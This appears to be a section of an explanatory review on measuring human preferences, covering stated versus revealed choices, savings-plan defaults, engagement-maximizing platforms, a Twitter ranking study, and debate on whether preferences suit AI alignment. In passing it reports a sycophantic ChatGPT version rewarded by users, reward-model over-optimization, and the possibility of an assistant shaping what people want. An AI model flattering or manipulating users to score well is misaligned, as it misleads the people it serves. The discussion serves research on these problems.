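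Some annotators may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the behaviour they wanted. Survey respondents who hope to influence a price or a policy have a similar motive. Strategic answers may improve or distort a reward model, depending on whether the developer wants to know what people like or what they think an AI system should do.

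### What carries over from consumer research

Collecting judgments of AI answers is a kind of stated-choice survey, but it lacks several features that consumer researchers use to make their surveys more realistic:

| | Binding conjoint survey | Paid annotation | Reactions in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Possible buyers | Annotators, often following guidelines | Users with their own requests |
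| What follows from the choice | They may pay and receive the product | They usually do not use the answer | They have already received the answer |
| How to reject everything | Choose "none" | Usually not possible | Give a thumbs-down or no reaction |
| How features vary | Independently, by design | Together, as models write them | Together, as models write them |

Annotators usually judge answers to questions they did not ask. Someone who compares two travel plans without taking the trip may not notice that a connection is too short. Annotators also do not have to read a long answer when they are in a hurry, so they might undervalue brevity, just as students who knew they would not really have to wait undervalued their time. Developers could test this hypothesis by asking people to compare answers to their own requests and then use the one they chose.

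Paying annotators a bonus for agreeing with others would reward them for guessing the majority's opinion rather than reporting their own, so it would not make their choices binding in the same sense.

In consumer research, hypothetical choices are often better at measuring which product people prefer than whether they would buy at all. This is encouraging for reward models, which need only relative preferences to pick the better of two answers. But hypothetical choices also favoured options that let people think well of themselves. Annotators might similarly reward cautious or polite answers more than they would as users.

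The missing "none" option matters when every answer is bad. Suppose one pair of answers has utilities of 2 and 1, another has −4 and −5, and using neither answer is worth 0. The better answer wins 73% of comparisons in both pairs, so the comparisons don't distinguish them. If people could choose between the better answer and nothing, they would choose the answer 88% of the time in the first pair and 2% in the second. This difference is essential for a system that has to decide whether to answer, ask for more information or decline. Developers could use the dual-response format, asking people which answer is better and then whether they would use it.

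Users' reactions come closer to a "none" option, because each person responds to a single answer. But the lack of a heart is hard to interpret when 99.9% of messages get none. A user who doesn't react may have disliked the message, or may have found it useful and moved on.

Consumer researchers would also vary features independently. Developers cannot do this for every feature of a text, but they can test the ones they suspect. They could show people the same answer with and without a bulleted list, a compliment or a farewell, then check whether the feature carries as much weight in the reward model's scores as in people's choices.

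Developers do have one advantage over most firms, which is that they can collect judgments of a language model's new answers during training and refit the reward model. A company that has built a hotel or a minivan cannot cheaply change it every week. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) updated both the language model and the reward model about once a week with fresh human judgments.

Refitting works because over-optimization makes the reward model's errors easier to find. In an earlier example, a reward model overrated an answer that occurred once in a million responses, and training raised its frequency to 2%. A thousand comparisons, each between two responses, would almost certainly not have included that answer before training, but would include it about 40 times afterward. If people dislike it, the refitted reward model can learn to give it a low score.

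Refitting a reward model to new comparisons corrects only the errors that the judges notice. If people reward flattery because they enjoy it, they will favor flattering answers in the new comparisons too. OpenAI would not have detected sycophancy by refitting its reward model to more thumbs-up ratings, but it might have by asking the same users a month later whether the advice had helped them.

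## Whether actual choices are the right standard

Most of the tests so far treat what people did as the truth and count any difference as an error in the survey. If 80% of employees say they would join a savings plan and 40% do, the survey was 40 points too high by that standard. The standard suits an employer budgeting for the plan, but one asking what its employees want should be less sure, because some may have meant to join and never filled in the form. Users also responded well at first to the sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI soon withdrew.

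### The case for relying on choices

Forecasters need to know what people will do, even if they will regret it. A firm that plans a factory based on a survey loses money if the expected buyers do not buy. A health planner who thinks everyone should have a vaccine still has to order the number of doses that people will use.

Choosing also means giving something up, which answering a question usually doesn't require. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) notes that economists have historically rejected self-reports as "cheap talk" for this reason. The evidence on hypothetical bias gives this view some support, since people overstate what they would pay and sometimes give answers that flatter themselves.

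Another argument is that people usually know more about their own lives than a researcher does. Beshears and colleagues treat a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla as a legitimate preference that ice cream parlours should cater to. Critics of a choice should have to give a specific reason to distrust it, because otherwise researchers could dismiss any choice they disliked as a mistake.

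The forecaster's argument holds even when people choose foolishly. The other two arguments hold only if choices reflect what people want. Economists call this a person's normative preferences, which represent their actual interests, and call the preferences they infer from choices revealed preferences.

### When choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues describe five circumstances in which revealed and normative preferences are likely to differ: defaults, complexity, inexperience, marketing and delayed consequences. Most of their evidence comes from retirement saving in the United States.

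Defaults have the largest effects. At four companies, new employees originally had to sign up for the savings plan, and 25% to 43% had done so six months after joining. The companies then enrolled everyone who did not opt out, and participation at six months rose to between 86% and 96%. The change in paperwork is very unlikely to have altered the interests of half the workforce. At three of the four companies, employees who stayed out were also giving up large matching contributions from their employer.

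Suppose a survey at these firms had predicted 80% participation. The prediction would have been 37 to 55 percentage points too high under the old default and 6 to 16 points too low under the new one. The survey's measured accuracy would have depended on the default, which has nothing to do with how truthfully people answered.

Complexity can put people off even when they can easily avoid it. Two firms let employees join a savings plan with a single preselected contribution rate and mix of investments, while keeping all the other options. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points.

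People with little experience make mistakes that they later stop making. New credit card holders pay five times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years. Each time someone pays a fee, such as a late fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. A model fitted to new customers' behaviour might imply that they were willing to pay $30 to settle a bill late, when most had not yet learned to avoid the fee.

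Marketing can distort survey answers and purchases in the same way. Funds that track the same index of 500 American shares charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and differences in service do not explain the gap. If investors trust a heavily advertised name, a conjoint survey would measure a high part-worth for that brand and correctly predict its sales, even though its customers would be overpaying.

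Decisions with delayed consequences raise a harder problem, because one person can have two conflicting preferences. Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that costs 4 units of utility and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. The person gives everything that is not immediate half its full weight:

Deciding in advance: ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = +1

Deciding on the day: ½ × 6 − 4 = −1

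Suppose someone truthfully says in a survey that they will invest next month, then doesn't. Making the survey binding would not settle whether to believe their answer or their later choice, because they would commit today to paying next month but refuse to pay on the spot. Both choices have real consequences, so an analyst needs another reason to prefer one of them.

People often notice the conflict themselves. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those employees planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. In the United States, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried in the past year, stopping for at least a day before they started again.

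### Looking for better evidence of what people want

Beshears and colleagues still want economists to learn from behaviour, but more selectively. They discuss six approaches and consider none of them perfect:

| Approach | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Make everyone choose, with no default | People may still not understand the options |
| Give more weight to experienced people's choices | Some decisions, such as saving for retirement, give little feedback |
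| Average over similar people, so that random mistakes cancel | The mistakes may all go in the same direction |
| Ask people what they want or think they should do | They may answer to make an impression |
| Rely on experts, or on people with training | The training may really be marketing |
| Estimate a model that separates mistakes from preferences | The model may be wrong |

When companies required employees to say by a deadline whether they wanted to join the savings plan, participation was higher than when employees had to opt in and lower than under automatic enrolment, but closer to the automatic enrolment level. Many employees who hadn't signed up under the old opt-in rule had apparently not decided against joining.

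A stated-choice task resembles this procedure, since respondents must pick something and can't end up with an option through inertia. When a survey predicts more participation than a firm observes, the survey may be closer to what people want. The influenza vaccination interviews, in which some people described practical barriers, suggest the same. But hypothetical bias also raises predicted participation, so we can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

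Some critics doubt that people have true preferences to find. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists used to assume that each person's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of context and revealed by their choices. Behavioural research has since found that people systematically violate the assumptions of consistency and independence from context. *Be Happy* discusses the worry that if biases are as common as behavioural economists believe, choices are a poor basis for judging welfare. *Preferences as fairness judgments* raises a similar doubt about discrete choice experiments, because ranking every alternative consistently places enormous demands on people.

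This objection is serious for a researcher who needs a complete ranking, but many decisions can be made with much less. In 2005, an American saver could choose among 8,454 mutual funds. Nobody has a considered ranking of all of them, but a saver can still clearly want an employer's matching contribution.

### How a well-meaning platform can harm its users

Online platforms rely on revealed preferences on a huge scale because they can easily record what people click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses a platform whose only goal is to benefit its users but which cannot observe how much they benefit, so it maximizes the length of their visits.

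Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side and views one item after another. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. If it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to leave.

The reflective side gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. On average, the reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which have only a cost. This gives

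average visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side foresees all this, so the user stays away altogether if the net benefit would be negative. Here are the results when v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
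| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform tested increasingly moreish content, visits would get longer until users abruptly stopped visiting. The longest possible visit, 30 items, leaves the user with no net benefit.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.95 by making its content interesting for longer, the average visit would double to 20 items and the net benefit would double to 40. Visits of 19 or 20 items can therefore mean that users are much better off or much worse off than before, and the platform could not tell which from an experiment that recorded only the length of visits.

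Moreishness is not always bad, either. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, so that v is 3 + p, the user's net benefit peaks at about 25, when p is 0.68 and visits last 12 items. Visits are longest, at about 40 items, when p is 0.97, but the benefit is then zero again.

Maximizing engagement can fail users even when they don't act on impulse. One set of instructional videos might solve a problem in two videos with a net value of 4 each, for a total of 8. Another might take ten videos with a net value of 0.5 each, for a total of 5. A platform that maximizes engagement would choose the second set because users watch more videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds interest for longer while providing less value per item. If no content is very moreish and all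 of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing benefit.

This theory describes what can happen and doesn't measure any platform. It assumes that the reflective side is right about what benefits the user, and that people correctly predict whether a visit is worthwhile, so on average they never end up worse off than if they had stayed away. Real users may misjudge whether a visit is worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. The model can explain the first result, since a user facing content with a p of 0.95 would lose almost nothing by stopping. It can't explain why anyone would become happier unless people overestimate what their visits are worth.

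### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement to what users said about individual posts. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

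Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also answered questions about its leaning, its hostility and their view of each political side. The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

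| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

When two bell curves are 0.47 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 63% of the time. At 0.06, the figure is 52%. The algorithm clearly affected how angry the tweets were, but hardly affected how much people wanted to see them. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. An analyst who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred the algorithm's choices, including political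 tweets they said they would rather not see.

The researchers also simulated a third timeline. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. They kept the ten with the highest scores and broke ties at random. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

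The drawback of ranking tweets by stated preferences was that it reduced only attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. The new timeline was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after reading Twitter's timeline. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore give people a more pleasant timeline in which they rarely meet opposing views.

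The result may differ for other kinds of groups. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate than a preference for one's own race or religion. They also found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets was a partial remedy, because it made the timeline much less hostile without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

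The comparison between Twitter's timeline and the most recent tweets is the stronger evidence, because the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. The third timeline was an exploratory simulation that nobody used. It was almost certain to score well on satisfaction, because the researchers built it from the same answers they used to measure satisfaction. A real platform would have to predict those answers for millions of unrated tweets, and choosing the tweets with the highest predictions would favour those whose predictions were too high. But it would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, perhaps including polite ones from political opponents.

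The effects on opinions may also fade. Participants reported their feelings immediately after each tweet. But a study of Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found that the platforms' algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Milli's participants considered their answers, but a timeline built from those answers still contained plenty of hostility towards the other side. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are an incomplete target for AI systems, however one measures them.

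One of their reasons is that a preference shows which option a person favours but not why. People construct preferences from values such as honesty, health or beauty, and a model that misses those values may not predict what people would endorse in a new situation. The judge that preferred a sympathetic reply because of its bulleted list made this kind of error.

Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a small extra sum of money in one country should decide the choice, but it may not. A logit model cannot represent this, because it gives each option a single number, so either one option is higher or the two are equal.

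Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system designed to satisfy them. An assistant could score well by giving people what they already want, or by influencing them to want things it can easily provide. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish this kind of influence from respect for people's agency.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by standards that suit its role and that the people it affects should agree on. A good assistant would help a person understand a choice like the one between two countries, without pretending to know the right answer. It would let people's values develop without manipulating them, and might refuse to help a user harm someone else. Asking users what they enjoy can miss such standards. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted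 stories, but their enjoyment does not settle whether it should reproduce them.

Defenders of preference-based methods can accept much of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realize human preferences. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from behaviour. He argues that people cannot fully articulate their values, so a machine must be able to respond to values that nobody has written down. Because his proposal treats behaviour as evidence of preferences rather than as the preferences themselves, the savings plans don't refute it, but they show how hard it is to infer preferences from behaviour. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell also denies that researchers plan to build one universal set of values into machines.

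A more practical defence is that preferences can be measured. The IEAI (2026), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that preference methods let developers assign values to options and connect them to abstract norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward models for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will usually trade one value against another.

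The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which means they are applying a standard rather than reporting what they like. But developers who want to train a system on the standards of a good assistant would still have to collect judgments from people, who would still disagree, make mistakes and face no consequences for their answers. Changing the question may not be enough either, because wording had only a weak effect on judgments in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments.

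### Prediction and benefit are separate questions

To budget for matching contributions to a savings plan, an employer needs to know how many people will join under the current rules. It can get this directly from enrolment records at similar firms, even if many employees will regret staying out. To decide whether to enrol people automatically, the employer needs to know which rule serves them better, which those records cannot show. Choices made without a default, the decisions of experienced employees and people's later views of their own savings are more relevant.

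Sales, vaccination registers, votes and toll-lane records can show whether a preference model predicts behaviour. To find out whether following the model benefits people, researchers would ideally assign some people at random to a system that follows it and others to an alternative, then measure results that the model was not fitted to. For a news feed, they might measure how users feel a month later. They might also measure how users treat political opponents, since a feed can please its readers while harming other people.

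Platforms could start with evidence that is cheaper to collect. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In the example above, with p at 0.9, users want to view 10 items but view 19, so the survey would show that they stay longer than they want to, which visit length alone can't show. Platforms could also check whether people are more satisfied after longer visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

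Unwanted time would be a poor optimization target, because a platform could reduce it to zero by driving all its users away. It is more useful as a check on whether engagement is still a reasonable guide to what benefits users.
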